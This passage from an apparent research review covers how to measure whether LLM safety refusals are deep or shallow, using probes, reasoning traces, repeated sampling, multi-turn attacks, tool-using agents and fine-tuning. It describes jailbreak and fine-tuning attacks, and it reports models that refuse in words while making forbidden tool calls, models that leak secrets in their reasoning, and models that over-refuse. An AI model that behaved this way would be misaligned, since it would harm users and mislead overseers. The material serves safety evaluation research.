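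The probe's near-perfect accuracy may come partly from recognising GPT's style. A jailbroken GPT model wrote the harmful training responses and the long harmful openings used for testing, while the benign training responses came from other sources. Another result suggests that style is not the whole explanation. When attacks on the prompt led Gemma-2-9B to write harmful replies itself, checking with the probe every 25 tokens cut the attack success rate from over 50% to 2%.

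The paper also compares the probe with safety classifiers that take only the text as input. This comparison is close to a text-only control. The results below are for Gemma-2-9B, with harmful openings of 500 tokens.

| | Harmful openings flagged, four test sets | Harmless XSTest questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the re-inserted header | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |
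| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |

The classifiers performed nearly as well as the probe on harmful text, so most of what the probe detected could also be detected from the text alone. The probe's clearer advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and used less compute. A stricter control would be to train a text classifier on the same examples as the probe.

*Any-Depth Alignment* calls the probe's flags refusals, which could seriously mislead readers. The probe's result describes a system in which separate software stops the model, so it doesn't show whether the model would stop on its own. Without that software, the same Gemma model almost never refused after those 500-token openings.

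After the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on harmful responses, the probe still flagged about 90% of harmful openings of 100 tokens, and on Llama-2 it flagged nearly all of them. This makes the probe valuable as a monitor but flawed as a measure of alignment, because its score barely changes when training removes the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure.

The probe at the header also reads a hidden state that does not occur in ordinary generation. The header starts a new reply, where safety-trained models are much more likely to refuse. The probe therefore shows what information the model can extract from the text when the header prompts it to, but not that this information was influencing the response before the header appeared.

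A strong refusal signal in a model's hidden states may not guarantee that the model will recover from a disturbance in the middle of a response. In *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, Park and Kim (2026) measured how closely models' hidden states aligned with refusal directions and found that this did not predict how well the models withstood such disturbances. They propose simulating the disturbances during training.

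### Missing evidence earlier in the prompt

Many safety probes read only the last token of the prompt. Doda (2026) tested this design on three chat models in *Before the Last Token*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Doda trained the probes on plain harmful and benign requests, then tested them on new harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside jailbreak templates.

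| Share flagged by the probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest questions | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the disguised requests but also increase false alarms, which are already frequent. Making the probe 16 times wider barely improved results on Llama and Mistral, and it worsened them on OLMo3.

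Doda then ran the same probes at every token of the prompt. For every missed request that could be located inside its template, the probe's score was high at the request and low at the end of the prompt. The probes also scored high somewhere in every harmless XSTest question, so this pattern is weak evidence that the model noticed the harm and the signal then faded.

A model of how the hidden states change over the whole prompt did better, flagging 97–98% of the disguised requests and 6–15% of the XSTest questions. It was not tested on harmless requests inside the same templates, so it might be detecting the templates rather than the harmful requests. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) provides separate evidence for looking beyond the last position. It found a pattern of activity at earlier layers and tokens that often persisted when an attack had suppressed the refusal signal at the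 end.

### Depth in components

Some researchers use "shallow" differently, to mean that refusal depends on a few parts of the network. These are mainly attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which process each token separately. Researchers measure a part's effect with activation patching, in which they replace its output on one request with its output on another and see how much the tendency to refuse changes.

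*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) uses patching to compare three kinds of safety training on base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The three are ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on replies that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, which learns from preferred and rejected replies. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after ordinary fine-tuning was a single attention head, which worked against refusal. After training on reasoning it was an MLP, and after ORPO the effect was spread over many MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects after all three kinds of training.

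Training and the choice of model therefore both affect where refusal happens inside the network. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* (2026) also describes a range from concentrated to distributed refusal, but attributes a model's place in that range to post-training rather than architecture.

Spreading refusal across more components did not reliably make a model safer. In Gemma, the effects were fairly even across components after both ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO, but the attack success rate on StrongREJECT requests was 31.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and zero after ORPO. ORPO used a different set of prompts, so the data may explain some of this difference.

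Nguyen, Dras and Naseem write that these internal structures predict weaknesses that standard behavioural tests cannot detect. But their evidence for the weaknesses comes from behavioural tests, and they interpreted the internal structures as matching it after the fact. The measurements are also somewhat unstable. Two runs of one Gemma model under the same settings gave different refusal results for 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

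Depth in components and depth in tokens are separate properties. A refusal could involve hundreds of components and still affect only the first token of the reply, or it could depend on a single component that acts at every position. All the attacks in this comparison changed the request, so the study doesn't show whether models with more distributed refusal recover better when an attack supplies the start of the reply.

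### When a probe is worth adding

A probe is most useful after a behavioural test has found a failure. If a model continues a harmful answer and a well-controlled probe detects no harm, the model may not have represented the text as harmful, and training on more varied harmful material might help. If the probe does detect harm, it is more likely that the representation of harm failed to change the output, which suggests recovery training or a closer link between that representation and the model's behaviour. Steering the hidden states can test which explanation is right.

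A probe can also serve as a monitor that stops a response. The evaluator should then report how often the probe flags harmful text and how often it flags harmless text, along with the same rates for a classifier that reads only the text. These rates should be kept separate from the model's own refusal rate. The tests need harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, including some that use the same templates, and harmful responses written by the tested model itself. If the model writes out its reasoning, the probe can also read the hidden states at those tokens.

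Outside evaluators need open weights or special access to read hidden states, since ordinary interfaces don't return them. Even with access, a probe cannot replace the recovery test. In the worked example, the hidden states of models A and B could both clearly signal harm after the first token of a harmful answer, and A would still complete that answer 90% of the time.

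## Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before its answer, and special tokens separate the two. "The first few tokens" can therefore mean the start of the reasoning or the start of the answer. A safety figure for such a model means little unless the evaluator says which part was measured.

Scores based on the opening tokens work especially badly on the reasoning. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled replies to harmful requests from two small models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. The vast majority began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. In the 8B model, those two words had nearly all the probability at the first position (0.55 and 0.45). A score that adds up the probabilities of refusal tokens would be near zero for this model,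 even on requests it refuses.

### Scoring the reasoning and the answer separately

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, scored both parts of the output and named the possible combinations.

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe reasoning | Safe | Escape |
| Unsafe reasoning | Leak | Unsafe |

Each of 15 models received about 41,000 prompts. Two judge models rated each part of the output from 1 to 5 on twenty principles, such as privacy and physical harm. A part counted as unsafe if its worst rating, averaged over the two judges, was at least 4.

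On average, the reasoning scored worse than the answers in all 15 models, but the largest difference was only 0.028 points. Serious failures were not always more common in the reasoning. On a separate set of 2,000 prompts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B produced 551 unsafe reasoning traces and 587 unsafe answers. Cases where both parts were unsafe appear in both counts, so escapes (safe reasoning, unsafe answer) outnumbered leaks (unsafe reasoning, safe answer) by 36. For MiMo-7B-RL-Zero the counts were 237 and 212, so leaks outnumbered escapes by 25. Checking only the reasoning or only the answers would miss failures in either model.

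Escapes, where safe-sounding reasoning leads to a harmful answer, are the reason not to treat such reasoning as evidence that the answer is safe. In one example from Li and colleagues, a user asked for recipes that could exist in a video game. The model reasoned about the game's setting, then gave instructions for making real weapons. Probing a model's hidden states doesn't reliably detect these cases either. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) collected 508 harmful responses whose reasoning read as safe. With thresholds set to flag 5% of safe responses, an ordinary probe caught 38.4% of the harmful ones, and a classifier that followed the probe's readings over the whole trace caught 42.1%. The difference was not statistically significant.

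A leak in a model's reasoning can do harm if an application shows the reasoning to users, stores it in logs or passes it to other software. *K2-V2* (2025), a developer's report on its own model, describes a test in which the model had to keep a password secret. While checking a user's guess, the model sometimes wrote the real password in its reasoning, even though its final answer was correct.

Struppek and colleagues counted harmful reasoning as a failure, while Peng and colleagues judged only the answer, so their failure rates are not comparable.

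Judges also tend to be less accurate on reasoning. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 safety classifiers on 5,000 outputs with separate labels for the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. Fourteen had a lower F1 score on reasoning than on answers. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that are flagged. Llama Guard 4 fell from 62.9% on answers to 50.7% on reasoning, while the best classifier fell only from 86.1% to 84.3%. Reasoning often discusses a harmful act before rejecting it, which may make it harder to label. Three language models supplied most of the reference labels by majority vote, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the labels. The sample that people check should therefore include reasoning as well as answers.

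### Predicting the outcome from the first reasoning token

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found little sign that reasoning about a request makes a model decide more carefully whether to refuse it. They tested four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B.

They used 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 benign ones of a kind models often refuse by mistake. Most of the harmful prompts were adversarial, because plain requests had become too easy. Qwen3-8B, for example, complied with 12% of AdvBench requests but 86% of the adversarial prompts. Four safety classifiers labeled each final answer, which counted as a refusal only if at least three labeled it as one.

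Ri and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict that vote from the hidden state at the first reasoning token, using some extra benign prompts. They measured its performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the probe scores a random prompt the model refused higher than a random prompt it answered. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probes reached 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or benign.

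The text of that first token was almost useless for the same task, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60 on the combined prompts, so the probe was not only recognising the word. But the hidden state also carries information about the entire prompt, so the probe may succeed partly by recognising the kinds of prompt that the model usually refuses. A text-only control would have to use the whole prompt to rule that out.

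The pattern also appears in decisions about tool use. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether two reasoning models would call an external tool. The probes had an AUROC above 0.90 on both benchmarks before the models had written any reasoning. Steering the hidden states changed the decision in up to 79% of cases, and the reasoning often justified the new decision.

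Ri and colleagues point out that an early decision can be fine, because the right response to some requests is obvious. An early decision becomes a problem if it is wrong and the reasoning can't correct it.

### Continuation variance

To find out how settled the outcome is partway through the reasoning, Ri and colleagues sampled eight reasoning traces for each prompt. They cut each trace after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and sampled eight final answers from every cut. If $q$ is the share of those answers that refuse, then

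$$\text{continuation variance} = 4q(1-q),$$

averaged over the traces. If half the answers refuse, the value is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the maximum. If 95% refuse, it is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19, and if all the answers agree, it is zero. With only eight answers, even a fair coin would average 0.875, because small samples are often lopsided by chance.

In all four models, continuation variance was already below 0.2 after 20% of the reasoning and then fell further. Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning mostly completes a course set early.

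An average of 0.2 could mean that nearly every trace has a refusal rate close to 5% or 95%, or that four fifths of the traces have a rate of 0% or 100% and the rest have a rate of 50%. Evaluators should therefore report the distribution as well as the average.

Continuation variance also can't detect a reversal in which $q$ changes to $1-q$. Suppose 5% of answers are refusals when the reasoning stops at the 20% mark, and 95% are refusals when it stops at the 80% mark. The continuation variance is 0.19 at both points, although the reasoning has reversed the outcome. A plot of $q$ itself would show the change.

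Ri and colleagues partly fill this gap by comparing models with reasoning switched on and off. They sampled 32 answers per prompt in each mode and found that the majority outcome stayed the same for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set. Reasoning made three of the models more willing to answer both harmful and benign prompts, and made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both. No model became consistently better at telling them apart.

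### When the reasoning seems to change direction

In some traces, the model seems to weigh up the request. To test whether this matters, Ri and colleagues took 500 prompts with four traces each and had three language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Depending on the model, between 15% and 34% of traces switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance at least once.

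For each switch, the researchers sampled 100 answers from the reasoning before it and 100 from the reasoning after it. About 74% of the switches came when the outcome was already locked, meaning at most 5% of the answers differed from the rest. For instance, a model might raise a legal worry when nearly all of its answers would comply anyway. Between 71% and 92% of switches had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate, though samples of 100 can miss small effects. Of the switches with a significant effect, 87–98% moved the answers in the direction the text suggested.

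Reasoning may matter more on borderline requests, and an average over many clear cases would hide this. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for prompts where different traces led to different outcomes, but repeated answers from any one complete trace almost always had the same outcome. On such a prompt, the model might refuse half the time, yet the continuation variance at the end of every trace would be near zero. Reasoning can therefore influence the outcome even when the final variance is low.

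For 32 of these prompts per model, they cut the reasoning after each sentence and had the model complete the reasoning and answer ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome. On one request about identity theft, two first sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average StrongREJECT scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome was determined more gradually.

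GPT-OSS-20B was also one of the four models with low continuation variance after 20% of the reasoning. The two results are compatible, because Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts whose outcome was undecided at the start. They also let the reasoning continue from each point where they cut it, whereas Ri and colleagues asked for an answer immediately. Training may explain the difference between the two models, but they also differ in size.

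### Refusal signals that drop at the end or the start

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, place the failure at the end of the reasoning. They trained a probe on the last token of refused and answered requests, then applied it at every position in the prompt and the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score rose, stayed high through much of the reasoning, and dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark its end. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Better-aligned models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3's thinking models, showed little or no drop.

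Yin and colleagues also found attention heads that lowered the refusal score at that point. Switching off a small set of them reduced the attack success rate to below 10%. This is good evidence that processing late in the reasoning contributes to the failure in those models.

Yang and colleagues took refusal directions from ordinary chat models and measured them in reasoning models from the same families. The two kinds of model looked fairly similar while reading a harmful prompt, but the signal fell sharply in the reasoning models at the first generated token, a drop the researchers call onset refusal collapse. The gap between the two models widened by 189% of their average signal strength in the Llama pair, compared with 20% in the smaller Qwen pair.

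The comparison is imperfect because a chat model's first token begins its answer, while a reasoning model's first token begins its reasoning. A chat model about to write "I'm sorry" should have a stronger refusal signal than a reasoning model about to write "Okay", even if both will eventually refuse. The 8B reasoning model showed a noticeable drop on harmless prompts too.

The start of the reasoning does affect safety, though. Making the reasoning begin with the word "Safety" cut the 8B model's attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 4.5%, and the 7B model's from 49.2% to 20.1%. Over-refusal can also rise. With a longer prefix of the same kind, the 8B model's error rate on XSTest went from 5.2% to 22.4%.

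### Do the three findings conflict?

The measurements showing an early decision, a collapse at the first token and a cliff at the end do not contradict one another. Onset refusal collapse concerns the average level of a signal, whereas the probe at the first token depends on differences between prompts. If the signal falls from 10 to 3 on prompts that the model will refuse, and from 8 to 1 on prompts that it will answer, the difference is still 2, so a probe can predict the outcome as well as before.

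The cliff is harder to reconcile with an early decision. If a model is set to refuse until the last few tokens, its eventual compliance should not be predictable from the start. However, the probe that revealed the cliff was trained on AdvBench requests that were refused and questions from ordinary conversations that were answered, so it may partly detect harmful subject matter. The high score during the reasoning could then mean that the model still represents the request as harmful, and the drop could reflect that it is about to comply. Zhao and colleagues found a similar separation between representations of harm and refusal at the end of the prompt.

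The explanations still differ in emphasis. Yin and colleagues describe a refusal that late processing suppresses, while Ri and colleagues describe an outcome mostly settled early. But their behavioural results partly agree. Cutting the reasoning short made the poorly aligned models refuse more often, and reasoning made three of the four models in the later study more compliant. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier work in which shorter reasoning also made answers less harmful. It is unclear how often the reasoning changes the outcome. Running the probes and the truncation test on the same models and prompts would help answer this.

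### Testing a reasoning model

These results suggest a procedure for open-weight models:

1. Choose harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, and include borderline cases of both kinds.
2. Sample several complete reasoning traces for each request.
3. Cut each trace at several points, for example at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length.
4. From each cut, sample several answers with the reasoning stopped there. On a smaller set of requests, also let the model continue reasoning before it answers.
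5. Judge the complete answers, and judge the reasoning separately.
6. At each cut, report harmful compliance, over-refusal and continuation variance, along with how often the majority outcome later reverses.

Step 4 needs both versions because stopping the reasoning shows what the model would answer at that point, while letting it continue shows whether the outcome is still open. *Thought Branches* (2025), a study of how hints influence reasoning, cuts traces after each sentence and samples 100 times from every cut. This gives much more precise estimates than eight or ten samples.

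Sampling eight traces per request, cutting each trace at five points and drawing eight answers per cut produces 320 answers per request, or 64,000 for a set of 200 requests. Letting the model continue its reasoning after each cut takes far more compute, because each sample may then run to thousands of extra tokens. An evaluator could reduce the total by starting with a few samples per cut and adding more only for requests where the answers disagree.

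If reasoning lowers harmful compliance from 40% to 25% but raises over-refusal from 10% to 25%, the model has mainly become more cautious. If over-refusal stays at 10%, the reasoning has helped it distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Ri and colleagues also tested nine safety methods for reasoning models on the four models, and none improved both rates on any of them.

| | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
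|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 86.9% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B with ThinkSafe training | 30.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, original | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with STAR-1 training | 71.7% | 14.8% |

Harmful compliance and over-refusal can each be misleading when measured alone. ThinkSafe looks very successful on harmful compliance, and STAR-1 looks very successful on over-refusal, even though STAR-1 made GPT-OSS-20B comply with nearly three times as many harmful prompts.

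Evaluators should also test a model in the mode people will use, with reasoning on or off. *SafeRBench* (2025) switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models of different sizes. Reasoning made the smallest model and the largest, with 235 billion parameters, riskier, but made the mid-sized ones safer. A result for one size or mode may therefore not hold for another. All the models in the truncation tests were open-weight and had at most about 20 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far those findings apply to the largest current models.

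## Repeated samples, later turns, tool calls and further training

Most of the measurements so far cover one request, one conversation turn and one fixed set of weights. But people also repeat requests, continue conversations, connect models to tools and train them further. A model that refuses once can still fail in any of these situations, so each needs its own test.

### Asking again

Rare failures add up over repeated requests, as they do over repeated openings. If a model fails on a given request 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 100 independent ones is about 63%. A benchmark average of 1% is harder to interpret. A model that always failed on 1% of requests and never on the rest would have the same average, but sampling each request 100 times would reveal no new failures. To predict the results of repeated use, an evaluator needs the failure rate for each request.

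Qi and colleagues sampled repeatedly while varying the settings, using 20 temperatures, nine values of top-k (which restricts the choice to the k most probable tokens) and 20 values of top-p (which restricts it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p). For each request they kept only the most harmful reply. By this measure, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful-response rate fell after recovery training from 54.9% to 11.3% on HEx-PHI and from 84.3% to 1.0% on MaliciousInstruct. Because these rates describe the worst of many replies, they are not comparable with an ordinary harmful-response rate. A baseline with the same number of replies at fixed settings would show how much of the 54.9% came from the unusual settings and how much from the extra attempts.

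In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five models 10,000 times, always at temperature 1.0 and without a jailbreak.

| Requests with at least one harmful reply | One greedy reply | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
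| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The failure rates in the right-hand column are probably too high, because the judge's false alarms also accumulate over repeated samples. One false alarm per 10,000 safe replies would give a perfectly safe model a failure rate of 63%. Angell and colleagues used a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge, and in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people agreed with only 22% of such a judge's flags. The differences between models are more informative because the same judge scored them all, but the judge's error rate may vary by model.

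In a smaller test, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times each, at temperature 0.8. None of their three scoring methods found a failure with one reply per request. When all 100 replies were scored, phrase matching reported a failure on every request, a fine-tuned classifier on 80% and a Qwen3 judge on 50%. After informally reviewing some of the results by hand, they put the figure at about 42%. Repeated sampling therefore uncovers real failures in this model, but more than half of those that phrase matching reported were probably spurious.

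The number of samples needed depends on the purpose. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found that single replies from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with labels based on many samples 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Larsen recommends one sample for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. These sample sizes are enough to learn how a model usually responds to a request, but not to find rare failures. Ten samples from Model A in the worked example would include a harmful reply less than 1% of the time.

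### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They draw replies from a modified model that fails often, then correct for the modification. To make the modified model, they steer the original's hidden states away from refusal. If $p$ is the original model's probability of a reply, $q$ is the modified model's, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a safe one, the estimated failure rate from $n$ replies is

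$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i).$$

In one variant, the modified model writes only the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest. The later factors of the chain rule then cancel, so the correction depends only on those first tokens. Suppose the modified model writes only the first token and, half the time, picks the one that begins a harmful reply. With 1,000 replies, the expected results for the two models in the worked example are as follows.

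| | Harmful replies | Correction for each | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 450 | 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 | 0.0009 |
| Model B | 15 | 0.03 / 0.5 = 0.06 | 0.0009 |

Ordinary sampling would find about one harmful reply in 1,000 from either model. Importance sampling estimates that rate from many more harmful replies. Its uncorrected counts also distinguish A from B, because they are in effect a recovery test. An evaluator who uses this variant should report both the estimated rate and the uncorrected counts.

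In the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling to produce matching estimates. The method requires the model's weights, and its estimates apply only to the exact wording of the request. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times with no adversarial intent, the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording.

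Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, build a tree of likely replies instead of sampling. At each step they keep the fewest tokens that together have 99% of the probability, up to a maximum of two. After eight tokens, a judge labels each branch, and they add up the probabilities of the harmful ones. Four models gave no harmful greedy replies to 100 requests, but their average harmful probability ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B. In a further test with jailbreak templates, the summed probability correlated fairly well with how often sampled replies were harmful (rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.73).

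However, eight tokens still cover only the opening of a reply, and the tree can discard the branch that matters. If Model A puts 0.999 of its probability on one refusal token, the tree keeps only that token and A scores zero. The tree would keep Model B's harmful token, which has a probability of 0.03, so B would look worse than A. The method is useful for finding fragile refusals that a single greedy reply would miss, but not for measuring depth.

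### Later turns in a conversation

A user can also spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless. Ma and colleagues, who trained models to decide whether to comply before replying, tested them on five sets of such conversations. The table shows the share of safe replies before and after training with the reward based only on the decision.

| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B: before / after | Qwen3-8B: before / after |
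|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | 84.9% / 98.4% | 82.6% / 99.3% |
| HarmBench requests | 62.5% / 99.5% | 52.5% / 97.6% |
| MultiBreak | 59.8% / 96.6% | 23.8% / 97.6% |
| AdvBench requests | 54.5% / 98.8% | 49.2% / 97.1% |
| MHJ | 38.0% / 58.5% | 22.3% / 75.2% |

The choice of conversations matters at least as much as the choice of model. MHJ, a set of attacks written by people, was the hardest set for both models even after training. An evaluator who used only CoSafe would have thought the untrained models fairly safe. The trained models also became much more cautious. Qwen3-8B's over-refusal rate on XSB rose from 15.6% to 56.8%.

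These rates alone don't show how much harm the conversation adds, because a model may fail on some of the same requests when a user asks directly. A matched test would present each request in three ways:

- directly, in a new conversation
- gradually, over several turns
- directly, after a harmless conversation of the same length

The main result would be the share of requests that the model refuses when asked directly but helps with by the end of the gradual version. The harmless conversation would show whether length alone weakens refusal.

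Comparisons between multi-turn conversations and direct requests should also use the same number of attempts. If each reply in an eight-turn conversation independently has a 5% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 34%. Eight separate attempts at the direct request, each with a 5% chance, would give the same figure. Only a failure rate above this baseline is evidence that the conversation itself weakened the model.

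The judge needs the whole conversation, since the last reply may complete something that earlier replies began. The tested model should also write its own earlier replies, because it may react differently to fixed replies inserted into the conversation. Each turn needs its own length limit. Ma and colleagues found that with one limit for the whole conversation, models in training learned to write long replies to the easy early turns, which left the difficult later ones cut off or unanswered. In an evaluation, the judge could easily mistake an empty final reply for a safe one.

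### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent is a model that can call tools, such as functions that search records or send money. It can do harm through a tool call, which a judge reading only the text will miss. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six frontier models from early 2026 in six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law. Each model had simulated tools and received requests for data or actions that the rules forbade. Software checked every tool call against those rules, and a list of phrase patterns detected refusals in the final text.

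Their main measure is the share of runs in which the model refuses in its final text but also makes a forbidden call. The separate rates of refusals and forbidden calls don't determine this share. If a model refuses in 50% of runs and makes a forbidden call in 50%, it might do both in half of the runs or in none.

All six models sometimes refused a request in words but also made a forbidden tool call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused in words (79%). Telling the models to check that each action was authorised made this less common, but 219 cases remained across the six models. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data but had no detectable effect on how often models attempted the calls.

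Some of these cases are less serious than they sound. The simulated tools returned all their data whatever the query, so in most fields any call to a data tool counted as forbidden. A model might look up a record, realise it should not share it and then refuse. That is still a failure if the rules forbid access, but a different one from exporting the record. A low rate can also mislead, because a model that never refuses in words cannot be counted as refusing while making a forbidden call.

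Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared separate runs instead. They gave five open-weight models the same kinds of harmful request in a plain chat and with tools available, using 384 matched sets per model. Their main measure, conditioned divergence, is the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call in the matching version with tools.

| | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Conditioned divergence |
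|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, which makes it look safest, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Reports of unsafe-call rates should therefore include the rate of tool use on benign requests, much as reports of refusal rates should include the over-refusal rate.

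The tool versions of the prompts named specific tools and the chat versions did not, so part of the divergence may come from the wording. Some may also come from ordinary variation between samples. Two useful controls would be to repeat the chat request and to add the tools without changing the prompt.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause in the models' hidden states. With tools available, the refusal signal was weaker in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls fairly well in all five (AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86). Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. The refusal signal therefore explains only part of the difference.

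A model can refuse in words after it has already made the tool call. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a 33.6% rate of this divergence across seven open-weight models. In a small pilot, training on text refusals carried over to tool calls in some models. In others, it led to repeated calls or stopped the model from using tools for benign requests.

Asking a model what it thinks of an action cannot replace observing what it does. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 often called an attack harmful when asked separately, yet carried it out in a test.

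### How further training removes refusals

A safety result applies only to the weights that the evaluator tested, and a few steps of further training can change the result. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The fine-tuning changed the first few output tokens most.

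Harmless training data can have a similar, smaller effect. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to summarise conversations, the rate reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600. They suggest that changes to the opening tokens are again the cause. Chat models have learned to begin helpful replies with stock phrases, while the summaries begin directly, so the first updates change the opening tokens sharply and may disturb the refusal openings as well. Evaluators who test the effects of further training should therefore measure safety after the first few steps as well as at the end.

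### Protecting the first five tokens

If fine-tuning removes refusals by changing the opening, holding the opening in place should preserve them. Qi and colleagues tested this with a training loss that limits how far each token's probability can rise above its value in the aligned model:

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\big(\beta_t\, m_t\big), \qquad m_t = \log \frac{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

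Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the limit at position $t$. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the loss multiplies each token's gradient by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma(-\beta_t\, m_t).$$

At the start, $m_t$ is zero and the weight is 1, so training proceeds as usual. As the model gives the token more probability, the weight shrinks. Once a token is 20 times more likely than it was in the aligned model ($m_t \approx 3$), the weights are as follows.

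| Position | $\beta_t$ | Remaining weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 2 to 5 | 2 | 0.005 |
| 6 onwards | 0.1 | 0.85 |

The loss nearly stops learning at token positions 2 to 5 but allows it at almost full strength from position 6. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it reduced the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning from 88.9% to 4.6%. Varying the limits shows that the reduction came from limiting learning on the opening tokens.

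| Limit during fine-tuning | Attack success after harmful examples | Maths accuracy after maths examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| Weak everywhere ($\beta$ = 0.1) | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| Stronger on the first five tokens | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Strong everywhere ($\beta$ = 2) | 0.5% | 2.1% |

A strong limit everywhere was slightly safer but prevented the model from learning the maths task. The result also depended on raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without this, the attack success rate was 29.1%, probably because the limit has no effect until the probabilities have begun to change. The gradual increase did not help ordinary fine-tuning, which still had an attack success rate of 89.4%.

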